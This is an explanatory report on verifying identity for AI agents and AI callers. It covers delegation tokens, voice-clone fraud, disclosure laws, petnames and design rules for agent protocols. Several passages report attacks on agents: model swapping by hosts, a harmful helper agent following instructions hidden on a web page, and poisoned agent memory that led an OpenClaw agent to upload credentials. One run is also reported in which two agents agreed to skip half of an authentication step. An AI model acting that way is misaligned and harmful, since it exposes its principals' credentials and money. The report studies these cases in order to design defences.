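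| Decentralised identifier (DID) | Depends on the type; often a record on a blockchain | A stranger still needs a reason to trust it |
| Workload certificate | A company's own servers, which check a running program before certifying it | Means little to other companies |

These options can work together. AIP uses domains for a company's long-lived agents and self-certifying keys for sub-agents that exist for a few minutes. According to Prakash, Uber, Stripe and Netflix already use workload certificates, which are mostly issued under a standard called SPIFFE. Prakash concedes that these certificates give stronger guarantees than AIP inside a company's own systems.

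The argument for DIDs is that holders can create them without asking a registrar. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need this because people can copy and retire agents very quickly, on platforms with no registrar in common. Prakash replies that a verifier still needs an outside reason to trust a DID, which brings back the central authority that DIDs were meant to avoid. This reply is persuasive for purchases, where the railway wants somebody it can bill or sue.

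An issuer can supply that reason by signing a credential about the DID's holder. In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a system and tried it on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Operations took seconds and cost less than a dollar. Their security analysis assumes that issuers are honest, so it doesn't show which issuers a stranger should believe.

### A key does not identify a model

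All these identities establish who holds a key. Ramil and colleagues point out that an operator could register a valid DID, build up a good reputation and then secretly swap the model for a malicious one. A workload certificate wouldn't reveal the swap, because it identifies the running program or its container, not the model's weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Even with unchanged weights, a model can give different answers to the same question. Otsuka and colleagues note that a credential verifying what an agent is therefore can't guarantee what it will do.

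Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, treat the host, the company whose computers run the agent, as the likely attacker. A host can replace the model or write the agent's messages itself, and they cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. In their system, a public document lists the agent's configuration and the kind of proof that must accompany each part of its output:

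- Trusted hardware can attest that a particular program ran without interference.
- A cryptographic proof can show that a computation was correct without anyone repeating it.
- A notarised web session can show that an answer came from a particular model provider, while hiding secrets such as API keys.

Grigor and colleagues judge notarised sessions the most practical choice for agents that rent a model through a private account. Notarised calls typically took less than three times as long as ordinary ones. But the method requires trusting the model provider, and the host can still run the agent several times and release only the answer it likes. They claim to authenticate the agent's output, and leave full independence from the host to future work.

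Ramil and colleagues combine a fingerprint of the model, a record of its behaviour, a key and a signed delegation from a responsible person. The behaviour record is meant to reveal whether the model has been swapped. It should expose a crude replacement, but it could miss a model that behaves normally until one large payment. Xu and colleagues have the verifier question the agent just before they deal, to check that its current state and abilities match its credentials.

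For the train ticket, proof of which model is running matters more to Maria than to the railway. She chose the assistant for its judgement and would want to know if somebody had replaced it. The railway can enforce a signed 200-euro limit whichever model is running.

### NIST and the IETF at the end of 2026

Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the NIST draft by Booth and colleagues named five focus areas but gave no implementation guidance. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also started a standards initiative for agents in February.

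The IETF was further along with identifying software than with carrying authority between companies. Its OAuth working group published the latest version of Parecki and Smith's draft on 2 November 2026. MCP already recommends the draft's method, although the standard is unfinished. The same group is working on transaction tokens, which record the original user as a request passes between services, but only within one trust domain, such as a single company's systems.

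Proposals for agents that work across companies were at an earlier stage. One broad draft on agent authentication, reviewed by Prakash, still had "TODO Security" in its section on authorisation. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposed signed Agent Cards that reveal only selected details, but that draft expired in September and a successor replaced it. AGNTCY lists a draft on sharing authorisation information between companies as work in progress. Until the IETF finishes a specification of this kind, the railway can check Maria's 200-euro limit only if it and reader.example have already agreed on a format.

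## AI agents that call and message people

The railway's booking software can at least check a signature. If Maria Lopez's assistant phones a restaurant instead, the owner who answers has only a voice and whatever appears on the phone's screen. Suppose the voice begins, "I'm an AI assistant calling for Maria Lopez of Harbour Foods." That afternoon a clerk at Harbour Foods gets a call in what sounds like Maria's own voice, asking for an urgent payment. Calls and messages like these can make several claims:

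| Claim | What a phone network checks | What a messaging app checks |
|---|---|---|
| The caller is an AI | Nothing | Nothing |
| The caller is a human | Nothing | Nothing |
| The caller speaks for Harbour Foods | At best, that the caller may use the number | On some services, that a business account belongs to the company |
| The caller speaks for Maria | Nothing | At best, that the message came from her account |
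| The voice is Maria's | Nothing | Nothing |

Even a correct carrier attestation wouldn't help the restaurant much, because it covers only the phone number, which probably belongs to the company that runs the assistant.

### Can people hear the difference?

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested whether listeners can recognise an AI voice in a scam call. They wrote four 10-to-15-second openings about bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize. Two American men recorded the scripts in calm and urgent tones, and a commercial speech program produced matching versions in two stock voices. Both sets included the same "uh"s, "um"s and pauses. Twenty-two people then labelled each of the 16 clips as human or AI.

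In a test by Bhatti and colleagues, listeners correctly identified voice clips as AI or human 37.5% of the time. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI, often with moderate or high confidence. Guessing would have produced a score of about 50%, since half the clips were AI, so the low score suggests that something in the recordings misled people. Perhaps the men who recorded the human clips sounded stilted reading out scripted hesitations. The researchers instead conclude that people can't tell the two apart. With only four voices in the test, the exact figure may not apply to others.

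Larger experiments found that people detect AI voices somewhat better than chance. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes one with English and Mandarin speech in which listeners spotted AI fakes about 73% of the time, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. In a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues, people correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time, and judged a cloned voice to be the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time. This last result matters more to the clerk, who is wondering whether the caller is Maria and may never consider whether the voice is synthetic.

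These listeners all knew they had to judge the voices, unlike someone answering a phone at work. Suspicion may not be enough to protect people. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people on scam calls often complied despite voicing doubts.

Text gives people fewer clues than a call about whether they are dealing with an AI. In a 2025 study by Jones and Bergen, judges chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a program, then picked which one was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Much stronger models are now available.

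### Frauds with cloned voices

Commercial tools can copy a voice from a few seconds of recorded speech, according to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025). The paper describes a 2019 case in which an energy firm lost €220,000 after a caller imitated a chief executive's voice. The fraud against the clerk at Harbour Foods would work the same way. Like the false invoice sent by email, it relies on an employee's reluctance to question the boss.

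Nobody has a good count of such frauds. The FBI's figure for business email compromise involving AI covers more than cloned voices. It also depends on victims recognizing that the criminals used AI, and the listening tests suggest they often wouldn't.

### The EU's duty to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect in July postponed the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems but not the one for Article 50, according to the law firm Cobalt.

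The article requires a provider, the company that develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, to design the system so that people know they are dealing with an AI. It exempts cases where this is obvious and systems that the law authorises for fighting crime, so the police may use an undercover AI that does not disclose that it is one.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), agents that make bookings, negotiate or buy things must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". On the phone, the agent must make a spoken disclosure at the start, and a tone alone or a vague word such as "assistant" isn't enough. The agent must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about it. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will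 deal with people, the provider should instruct it to identify itself wherever contact is reasonably likely.

The article itself mentions only the fact that the system is an AI. The duty to name the principal is the Commission's interpretation in its guidelines, which aren't binding, so a company that runs an assistant could dispute in court whether it has to name Maria.

The article also covers cloned voices. Anyone who uses AI professionally to produce a deepfake, a realistic imitation of a real person, must disclose that it is artificial. The Commission counts any activity that regularly earns money as professional, so a career fraudster who imitates Maria without disclosing it is breaking the law, though the rule is unlikely to deter them.

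The Act requires providers to put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio and make it detectable, which is the closest it comes to giving receivers a way to check. The grace period for systems already on the market ended on 2 December 2026, according to *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The clerk's phone would need software to look for the mark, and the mark would have to survive the compression of a phone call. A criminal can also choose a speech program that adds no mark, so unmarked audio may still be synthetic.

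### US federal rules

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices (Commissioner Gomez, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, 2024). Callers generally need the recipient's consent in advance. According to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, the call must also begin by stating who is responsible for it and give a phone number during or after the message.

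These rules require the caller's name but not a statement that the voice is AI. Later that year, the FCC (2024) proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and new rules for them. The proposal would require callers to disclose an AI voice at the start of the call, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements*.

Other proposals would loosen the rules. In October 2025 the FCC suggested amending the requirement to give a phone number in prerecorded calls, according to the lawyers Hutnik and Wainwright (2025). In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political groups make unsolicited calls to mobile phones with artificial voices. It argued that the current rules restrict free speech and that the calls would help campaigns reach voters in more languages, according to ABC News' *FCC considers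 allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Gomez predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". An FCC spokesperson said in October that the agency had no plans to issue an order on the request, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

### California's rules on bots and companions

California's 2018 bot law covers online conversations but not phone calls. It forbids using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

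A second law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must give clear notice that it is an AI. When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must repeat the notice at least every three hours during a continuing conversation. People harmed by a violation can sue.

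### Who writes the disclosure?

Under all these laws, the operator writes the label and nobody vouches for it. An honest company will make its assistant announce itself, but a prankster can call the restaurant and say the same sentence about Maria Lopez, and the owner can't tell the two calls apart.

The laws still have some value because most companies that run assistants want to stay in business, so they will give their customers accurate disclosures. Regulators also gain an offence that is easier to prove than fraud, since a recording of the call shows whether the caller made the announcement. But the clerk will already have sent the money by the time regulators find the caller.

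Disclosure may even help dishonest callers, because people who are used to AI callers identifying themselves as AI may assume that a caller who doesn't is human.

### Moltbook and the claim to be an AI

Joining Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, meant claiming to be an AI rather than a human. *Agents run amok* (Kirk, 2026), written for the login company Okta, describes how an owner registered an agent by downloading a few instruction files and a small software package. Moltbook then issued an API key that let the agent post.

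But a person could use the key to send text they had typed, or a simple script could use it to send the same advertisement all day. Moltbook soon counted more than 1.6 million agents, though Kirk notes that some were simple spam bots.

Moltbook also failed to protect its agents' API keys. Its developers accidentally left a database key in code that every visitor's browser downloaded. Anyone who found it could read the agents' API keys in the database and post as somebody else's agent. Kirk gives the example of a popular agent that starts promoting a cryptocurrency fraud. The database also exposed owners' email addresses and the agents' private messages. Moltbook fixed the fault after at least two parties reported it.

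Better security would have protected the accounts, but it would not have shown that AIs were writing the posts. The notarised sessions that Grigor and colleagues propose could show that a post came from a certain model provider, though a person could still have told the model exactly what to write.

### Verified names for AI callers

Call branding, which the FCC has proposed for calls with an A-level attestation, could cover AI callers too. If Maria's AI assistant called a restaurant, the restaurant's phone would show the name of the company that runs the assistant. The restaurant's owner would know whom to complain to, but would still have only the assistant's claim that it was calling for Maria, because the carrier knows only its own customer, the company.

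The signed call data could also include a mark for AI callers. The carrier would have to rely on the customer to disclose that the caller is an AI, or analyse the sound of the call. Analysing the sound would mean having software listen to private conversations, and the software would probably make mistakes.

A label based on how a voice sounds would also misdescribe people who speak through a synthetic voice because of a disability. In 2024, the FCC proposed exempting these callers from its rules on artificial voices. A better rule would depend on whether a person or an AI decides what to say. The European Commission's guidelines similarly don't require disclosure when a person uses AI tools to help them communicate with someone.

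### Calling back on a known number

The clerk can hang up and call Maria at the number in the company's directory. This works because a fraudster who displays Maria's number or imitates her voice still can't answer her phone. The clerk needs no new technology, and can check both that the voice is Maria's and that she wants the payment made.

The number must come from somewhere the caller doesn't control. A number given during the call doesn't help, even the one US rules require in artificial-voice calls, because a fraudster would supply their own. Public listings can also be wrong, as Carroll's false Cloudflare entry showed. A thief who has taken over Maria's phone line would also pass the test.

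A customer who calls back on a bank's main number may wait in a queue and reach someone who knows nothing about the earlier call. Banks can shorten the process by giving each call a reference number. The restaurant has a harder problem because it has no record of Maria. It can reasonably accept a booking for two without checking, and it can ask for a deposit for a large party.

### A signed statement through the receiver's own app

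Another approach is to send the proof separately from the voice. The delegation tokens that agents could show to a booking system might be adapted for people like this:

1. Before dialling, the assistant prepares a statement that names Maria, the company running the assistant, the purpose of the call, the number it is about to ring and the time. Maria's key signs the statement.
2. The assistant sends it over the internet to an app that the restaurant already uses, such as its booking service.
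3. The app checks the signature and compares the number and time with the incoming call.
4. The app shows that an AI assistant is calling for Maria Lopez to book a table.

The caller can't write on that part of the screen, and a fraudster can't reuse the statement for a call to somebody else. But the app needs evidence that the key is Maria's. This is easiest for banks, because their customers have already installed the bank's app and logged in. The British bank Monzo, for example, shows in its app whether it is currently calling the customer.

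Between strangers, a third party has to vouch for the key. The European Commission suggests the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app where people can store official proof of their identity, and a proposed equivalent for businesses. These could hold attestations of an agent's identity and permissions. Under the guidelines, agents are asked to disclose their identity verifiably only "to the extent feasible", so using these wallets is optional.

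Sending such statements would create a record of who calls whom and why, which the booking service could read. A statement can reveal less by proving only what the business needs to know. A restaurant may need to know only that the assistant's operator has a real customer behind the booking, while a bank moving money needs the customer's name. People without a smartphone or the right app couldn't use the system, but they could still call as they do now unless businesses began refusing calls without a statement.

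### Proving that someone is a person

A personhood credential would let people prove that they are human without saying who they are. An issuer checks each person once, using identity papers or a body scan, and puts a credential on their phone. The phone can prove to a website that its owner has the credential. In the more careful designs, each website receives a different code, so websites can't combine their records about the person. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, issues such credentials after scanning people's irises.

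Such a credential shows that a human obtained it, but its owner can lend it to an AI agent or sell it. It also would not help the clerk at Harbour Foods, because the fraudster imitating Maria is a real person and could get one too. It is more useful for limiting how many agents each person can run. A network like Moltbook, with 1.6 million accounts, could allow five per person, which would make the network much harder to fill with spam.

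Privacy critics object to giving an issuer a body scan or a passport. Supporters reply that the issuer can delete the scan and use cryptography that keeps it from seeing where people use their credentials. Users have to trust the issuer to do both, but websites would learn much less from a credential than from a copy of a passport.

Websites that demanded a credential would shut out people who have no identity documents, can't reach a scanning office or refuse to be scanned. Many issuers with different methods would help, but one person could then collect a credential from each, which would weaken the limit on how many a person can hold. Websites would also have to choose which issuers to accept, and few might accept a refugee whose only credential came from a small charity.

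## What the cases share, where they differ, and rules for agent protocols

The table sets the ten cases against the five questions from the opening section.

| Case | Who writes the label | Stable identifier beneath it | Who vouches, and what a mistake costs them | What the receiver sees | What still gets past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller ID | The caller's side | A number that a carrier assigned | The originating carrier; occasional fines | A number, often a name, sometimes a tick | Rented numbers, careless attestations |
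| Email | The sender | The domain | The domain's owner, for its own domain only | Mostly the display name | False display names, lookalike domains, stolen mailboxes |
| Text messages | The company that sends | A company number, where a register requires one | The register and the carriers; fines in Australia | A name above a thread | Vague names, ordinary numbers, illegal base stations |
| Messaging apps | The account holder | An account, phone number or workplace domain | The app's owner; rarely anything, though the EU fined X | A profile name, sometimes a badge | Copied names, stolen accounts |
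| Website certificates | The applicant | The domain; a company registration number | A certificate authority; browsers can drop it | The domain | Lookalike domains, firms that share a name |
| Web crawlers | The crawler | An IP address, or a domain that publishes a key | The crawler's own domain | A line of text, sometimes a signature | Unsigned crawlers that pose as browsers |
| Chat names | The account holder | The platform's user ID | The platform, for the account; the agent's owner, for who may command it | A name, an ID and a message | Stolen accounts, orders in quoted text |
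| Agent Cards | The agent's operator | A domain or key | Often nobody | The card's text | False descriptions, unfamiliar keys |
| Delegation and payment | The agent or its developer | A web address or key | The principal, by signing; a payment network | A consent screen or a token | Bad purchases within the limit |
| AI callers | The caller | A phone number or account | Nobody, for the claim to be an AI or to act for someone | A voice and a number | Any false claim about the principal |

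### Four patterns and the cases that strain them

Attackers can get past an identity check by moving to a field it doesn't cover or by finding somebody who does the check badly. Once domain owners could protect the From address, a fraudster could still write the boss's name in the display name and pass every test. The fake Biden calls instead put a false number in the field that STIR/SHAKEN covers, and they got through because Lingo vouched for it.

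A scheme is only as reliable as its least careful attester, and a few careless ones can cause most of the harm. The FCC's May 2026 notice cites the phone company ZipDX, which attributed 80% of the illegal calls it analysed to 25 carriers, while the FCC's robocall database lists 10,872 voice providers. The notice also quotes Numeracle, a call-branding company, which points to a financial motive, since carriers earn money from the volume of their traffic, whatever its quality.

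On average, though, calls with an A are less likely to be robocalls, even with careless carriers included. According to TransNexus, robocalls made up 3.2% of all the calls it measured in August 2026 and 1.6% of those with an A, the top grade. That difference is useful to a spam filter, which works on averages, but it doesn't help the victim of a fraudster who chose a carrier for its carelessness.

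When adoption is optional, criminals can still use the names of organisations that haven't joined, as they could under Singapore's voluntary register. But partial adoption can protect those who adopt. In Hu and Wang's test, Gmail blocked every message that forged a domain with a strict policy, although hardly any domains had one. This worked because a mail server can look up whether a domain's owner takes part. By contrast, a phone that gets an unsigned call can't determine whether the caller's carrier never signed it or an old circuit lost the signature.

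Verifying a name doesn't show that its holder is honest. The developer of the fake Postmark tool was the rightful holder of its name on npm, and used the tool to copy other people's email. No scam text has come from Singapore's "gov.sg", but only government agencies can send under that name, and they are accountable for what they send. A name is evidence of honesty to the extent that dishonest people can't get it or would soon lose it.

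### Regulators, attesters and receivers

The cases differ in who can punish bad labels. Singapore's government gave Apple and Google six days to act on names that imitated its agencies. Browser makers have similar power over certificate authorities without a law, because an authority can't sell certificates once browsers stop trusting it. Nobody has comparable power over people who publish Agent Cards.

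Thousands of carriers can vouch for a US phone call, so a fraudster refused by one can try another. With a single attester, the fraudster has no other attester to try, but one bad decision affects every receiver at once, as happened when Twitter began selling its blue check.

The cases differ most in who or what receives the label. When Chrome hid company names from millions of people, their behaviour barely changed. A password manager, by contrast, compares the domain every time. AI agents combine both kinds of receiver, because their software can check every message exactly, while the model that makes the decisions reads labels as text.

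*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that divide a job among other agents. In each of 1,890 tasks, one of four helpers had a harmful goal, such as following an instruction hidden on a web page, and the other three served the user. The lead agent saw a label for each helper, such as whether it belonged to the lead agent's own model family. The lead agent obtained the harmful helper's answer in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. In the paper's examples, the mix of models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not account for the whole rise.

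Mao and colleagues then added proof that the labels were genuine, using one model, MiniMax-M3, in three software environments. The score for harm at the end of the task rose in all three, from 17.6 to 24.1, from 20.6 to 23.4, and only from 16.7 to 16.9. They attribute the increases to the proof making the label more credible. The label was true, but a helper's model family is not evidence of its goal.

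Hiding the labels improved 20 of the 24 results compared, and the paper calls it the most consistent defence. But final harm still rose slightly in two of the three environments. The experiment is better evidence against trusting labels shown to a model than it is for any one remedy.

### Zooko's triangle

Display names, domains and keys each lack something, and *Names* (2001), an essay by the programmer Bryce "Zooko" Wilcox, explains why in terms of three properties. A name is readable if people can remember and use it. It is secure if an attacker can't make a lookup return the wrong answer, as judged by an agreed policy on who owns the name. It is distributed if no central authority controls the names.

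The argument turns on whether a receiver can check a name alone. If an agent's name is a digest of its public key, the receiver can compute the digest, ask for a signature and be sure, without consulting anybody. Nobody can remember such a name, though, because it is a long string of random characters. "Northgate Payments" is easy to remember, but nothing in those words proves who owns them, so the receiver has to ask an authority. Each common kind of name therefore has two of the properties:

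| Name | Readable | Secure | No central authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name on an Agent Card | Yes | No | Yes |
| A domain | Yes | Yes | No |
| A public key | No | Yes | Yes |

This became known as Zooko's triangle. Wilcox said, "I didn't prove that it is impossible to have all three features," but he wanted anyone who thought they had managed it to first state the policy that decides who owns a readable name. Certificate authorities had no such policy when a second company named "Stripe, Inc" appeared.

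Finch (2012) objects that the properties aren't independent. A central authority can withdraw a name or give it to someone else, which is an attack on the binding, so the "Yes" for a domain's security is correct only if the registry behaves well.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) defend domains in *Why Naming Matters*, slides for an IETF meeting. They argue that the triangle mistakes coordination for central control and wrongly expects a name to prove its own ownership. ICANN, which coordinates domains, allots only the endings, and each domain's owner controls every name beneath it. They would give each agent a domain name and a key, and let receivers choose whom to trust to certify the key. This spreads control more widely than the triangle suggests. But a registry can still take back northgate.example, so their design improves on Wilcox's centralised option but does not remove the choice.

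*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) credits AGNTCY's agent directory with all three properties because it ties readable descriptions to digests and signatures. But the unique digest is separate from the readable description. Two agents could both carry the description "pays invoices", and the directory's design, as the survey explains it, doesn't determine which of them may call itself Northgate.

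### Petnames

Wilcox listed a way to live with the triangle. The user's computer keeps the unreadable secure name and shows the user a readable one that the user has chosen. Such a private name is a petname. Marc Stiegler's *An Introduction to Petname Systems* (2005), in a passage that *Pet Names*, a set of personal notes, reproduces, separates three parts:

- The key is unique everywhere and hard to forge, but nobody needs to remember it.
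- The nickname is what the key's owner would like everyone to call them. Anyone can choose the same one.
- The petname is the user's own name for that key. Each petname refers to one key and each key has one petname.

A petname doesn't have to be secret, as Stiegler explained in the comments on the blog post that introduced the paper (iang, 2005, *Marc Stiegler*). The program must display petnames differently from text that other people wrote, so that users can recognize the names they assigned.

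Close's *Petname Tool* put the idea into a web browser. A customer visiting PayPal types "small payments" into a toolbar box and sees that note on every later visit. At paypai.com the box shows "untrusted". Close reasoned that the attacker has chosen everything else on the screen, including the page, the address and any certificate. The tool protects existing relationships but, as Close acknowledges, doesn't help with new ones.

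*Petnames*, by Christine Lemmer-Webber, Mark Miller and colleagues, describes "edge names" for new callers, which come from somebody the user already knows. A call from a stranger might appear as "Alyssa ⇒ Jane Nym", meaning that the person saved as Alyssa calls this number Jane Nym. A business directory can also be one of several sources of edge names. If the name a caller proposes for itself matches one the phone has already seen, the phone adds a number, as in "Pizza Piano.2". Under that rule, Ash would have seen the impostor as "Chris.2".

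A phone's contact list is nearly a petname system. The main weakness of petnames is that they are only as reliable as the identifiers beneath them, so a spoofed call can come up as "Mum". The other weakness is the effort of assigning names. In *Petnames & Zooko's triangle*, ianG (2013) wrote from experience with a payment design that too many things needed names, and called the result "addressbook explosion".

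### Naming agents

Agents can recognise one another by comparing keys, but the people who supervise them need readable names. This suggests treating a key or domain as the agent's identifier, the name on its Agent Card as a nickname, and the name in the receiver's own records as a petname. Harbour Foods' accounts system already has an entry and a number for every supplier, so adding a key to each entry would avoid much of the work that defeated ianG.

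Tying the local name to the key needs care. OpenClaw's adapters got it wrong by looking up the owner's listed names among editable display names. The owner should confirm the match once, through a channel an impostor doesn't control, and the software should never repeat the lookup by name.

Stiegler's safeguard also needs changing for agents. A person can see that a green box on the toolbar isn't part of the page, but a language model may be unable to tell its operator's text from a stranger's imitation of it. The software around the model therefore has to keep petnames in its own records and act on those records.

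### Seven rules, with their costs

The first rule is to authorise on stable identifiers, in software outside the model. The false Chris succeeded because a model had to judge a name. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025), researchers gave agents signed credentials but let the models run the login routine from written instructions. Models dropped or misspelt fields in credentials, which broke the signatures. In one run, two agents agreed to skip half of the authentication and then issued a credential. That was the only security failure in hundreds of runs, and the models were from 2024 and 2025. The researchers still plan to move the routine into fixed code. This is less convenient, because owners must find and enter IDs, and fixed code can't make sensible exceptions.

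Protocols should also mark unverified text as unverified, as Singapore and Australia do for text messages from unregistered sender names. Agent software could also withhold self-written names from the model when it chooses an agent. These measures would make newcomers look suspicious or go unnoticed, and a lead agent would lose information that may help it choose a cheap helper for an easy job.

When an identity claim has been checked, the label should state what was checked and by whom. Twitter's check mark looked the same after the company dropped the verification behind it. A label such as "Controls northgate.example, checked by a certificate authority on 3 December" is much harder to keep using without the check than "verified" is. Few people in a hurry will read the detailed label, so it is more useful to programs and in later disputes.

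A grant of authority should tie the agent to the principal and to limits on what it may do. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (2026) lists three attacks on grants: altering one in transit, presenting one under a false user or agent ID, and reusing a genuine one for a different agent or user. A signature over the whole grant exposes the first. To detect the other two, the receiver must know the keys of both parties and check that the grant contains them, along with the task and an expiry time. Otsuka and colleagues add that each handover must narrow the permitted actions, as the token for Maria's train ticket did. The drawbacks are that people must set limits in advance and that every business that reads the grant learns something about them. When an agent phones a person, that person's own app can show the grant.

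Attesters should face penalties for their errors. The telecom company Lingo had to pay $1 million and accept a compliance plan that the FCC called the first of its kind, according to The Record's *Telecom company hit with $1 million penalty over AI-generated fake Biden robocalls*. A registry that listed an impostor as Northgate could likewise have to compensate the victim, or lose its place among the registries that client software trusts. Attesters that face such penalties will charge more and turn away applicants they doubt, including some honest ones.

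Agent protocols need a way to revoke keys and grants before they expire, which the first version of the Agent Identity Protocol lacks. Revocation limits the damage from a copied token better than short lifetimes do, but the receiver must check the token's current status before each use. Whoever can revoke a credential can also block its holder from using it, as when Carroll lost his certificate over a company name that was correct.

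Finally, software should fail closed for high-stakes actions, which means refusing to act when a check fails or gives no answer. In tests by Mao and colleagues, once an agent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. When contrary evidence arrived and the lead agent changed course before its first action, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when it changed course afterwards. Forcing a check before any change raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds in one environment. Failing closed also stops legitimate activity whenever the checking system breaks, and Ireland postponed blocking texts because it feared this. These drawbacks are worth accepting for actions that involve payments, deletions or private data.

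### A billing agent asks to change bank details

Suppose that Harbour Foods buys fish from a firm called Tidewater. Its purchasing agent receives a message from "Tidewater supplier billing agent". The message announces that Tidewater has changed banks, gives a new account for all unpaid invoices, and offers a phone number for questions. What the software should do depends on what comes with the message:

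| Evidence with the request | Response |
|---|---|
| The name alone | Treat the sender as a stranger and change nothing |
| A valid signature from tidewater-billing.example | The same, because Tidewater's entry in the accounts has a different domain |
| A signature from the key on file, with a grant to send invoices | Accept that the agent is Tidewater's, but refuse a change that its grant doesn't cover |
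| The key on file, and a grant signed by Tidewater for this change | Hold the change and any payment due until a person has confirmed it |

The last row is strict even though every signature is valid, because a thief might have copied Tidewater's keys, just as some criminals write from a supplier's real mailbox. A clerk at Harbour Foods therefore rings Tidewater on the number Harbour Foods had on file before the message came, not the one in the message. The clerk would do the same if the request came by phone in what sounded like the voice of Tidewater's bookkeeper.

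After the call, a person enters the new account in the payment system, where the model can read it but not change it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) shows the danger of keeping such details in the agent's own notes. The researchers planted a false backup address in the file where an OpenClaw agent keeps facts about its owner. When later asked to copy its settings to "my backup location", the agent uploaded credentials to that address. It identified the upload as sensitive but treated the address as one its owner had approved. An attacker could plant a false bank account number in that file the same way.

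If Tidewater really has changed banks, it may wait an extra day or two for its money. That delay is minor compared with the average loss from business email compromise. None of this would stop a dishonest manager at Tidewater who both signs the grant and answers the phone.

### Objections to binding everything

Privacy is the most serious concern. Ramil and colleagues define an agent's "total identity" as the union of its identities in every setting where it works. That information could help an investigator trace a harmful agent, or help a data broker assemble one person's bookings, purchases and searches. Petnames partly address this, since recognising a returning party requires only the same key as last time, not a legal name. An assistant could also use a different key with each business. Neither approach helps where a bank needs to know its customer, or where receivers refuse unsigned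 messages.

Attesters also gain power. Wilcox complained in 2001 of paying "a tax" to the companies and governments behind central naming. Today 11 authorities issue the certificates for signing US phone calls, and site owners are arguing over who approves signed crawlers. Self-issued identifiers don't reliably avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues note that one common type depends on the domain system and that most users of blockchain types reach the blockchain through a central provider. Receivers can keep their own lists of whom to trust, as Harbour Foods does with its suppliers. But for strangers, most small firms will probably accept whatever list comes with their software, which leaves the power with the company that wrote the list.

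Strict identity checks would fall heavily on small operators. The FCC proposes that carriers collect formation records, copies of identity documents for owners and managers, the names of everyone with a 10% stake, and a physical address from each company that sends them calls. The address couldn't be a shared office without its own suite or floor, though a company could explain why it can't supply something. If an agent registry copied this list, it would be a serious obstacle for two programmers working in a shared office. Proving control over a domain is easy for them, so a registry could ask for only that until an agent handles money or private data. But stricter penalties for attesters make small customers less attractive to serve, so the burden on small operators would grow as attesters become more accountable.

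### Where a self-asserted label is good enough

Many exchanges don't need verified identity, because the receiver would do the same thing for a complete stranger. An agent can call itself anything when it asks for tomorrow's weather, reads a public page at a modest pace, or books a table for two. Searching for agents by their self-written descriptions is also reasonable, provided that the searcher checks the identifier before handing over anything valuable. However, a request that is harmless once can cause problems when repeated, as when a restaurant receives forty unverified bookings for one Saturday night.

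In *Petnames*, a man is collecting pizzas for a lecture when he gets a call from an unknown number with the self-asserted name Pizza Piano. The caller says they have run out of olives. The man has no proof of who is calling, but he can't imagine why anyone would lie about it, so he asks for mushrooms instead.
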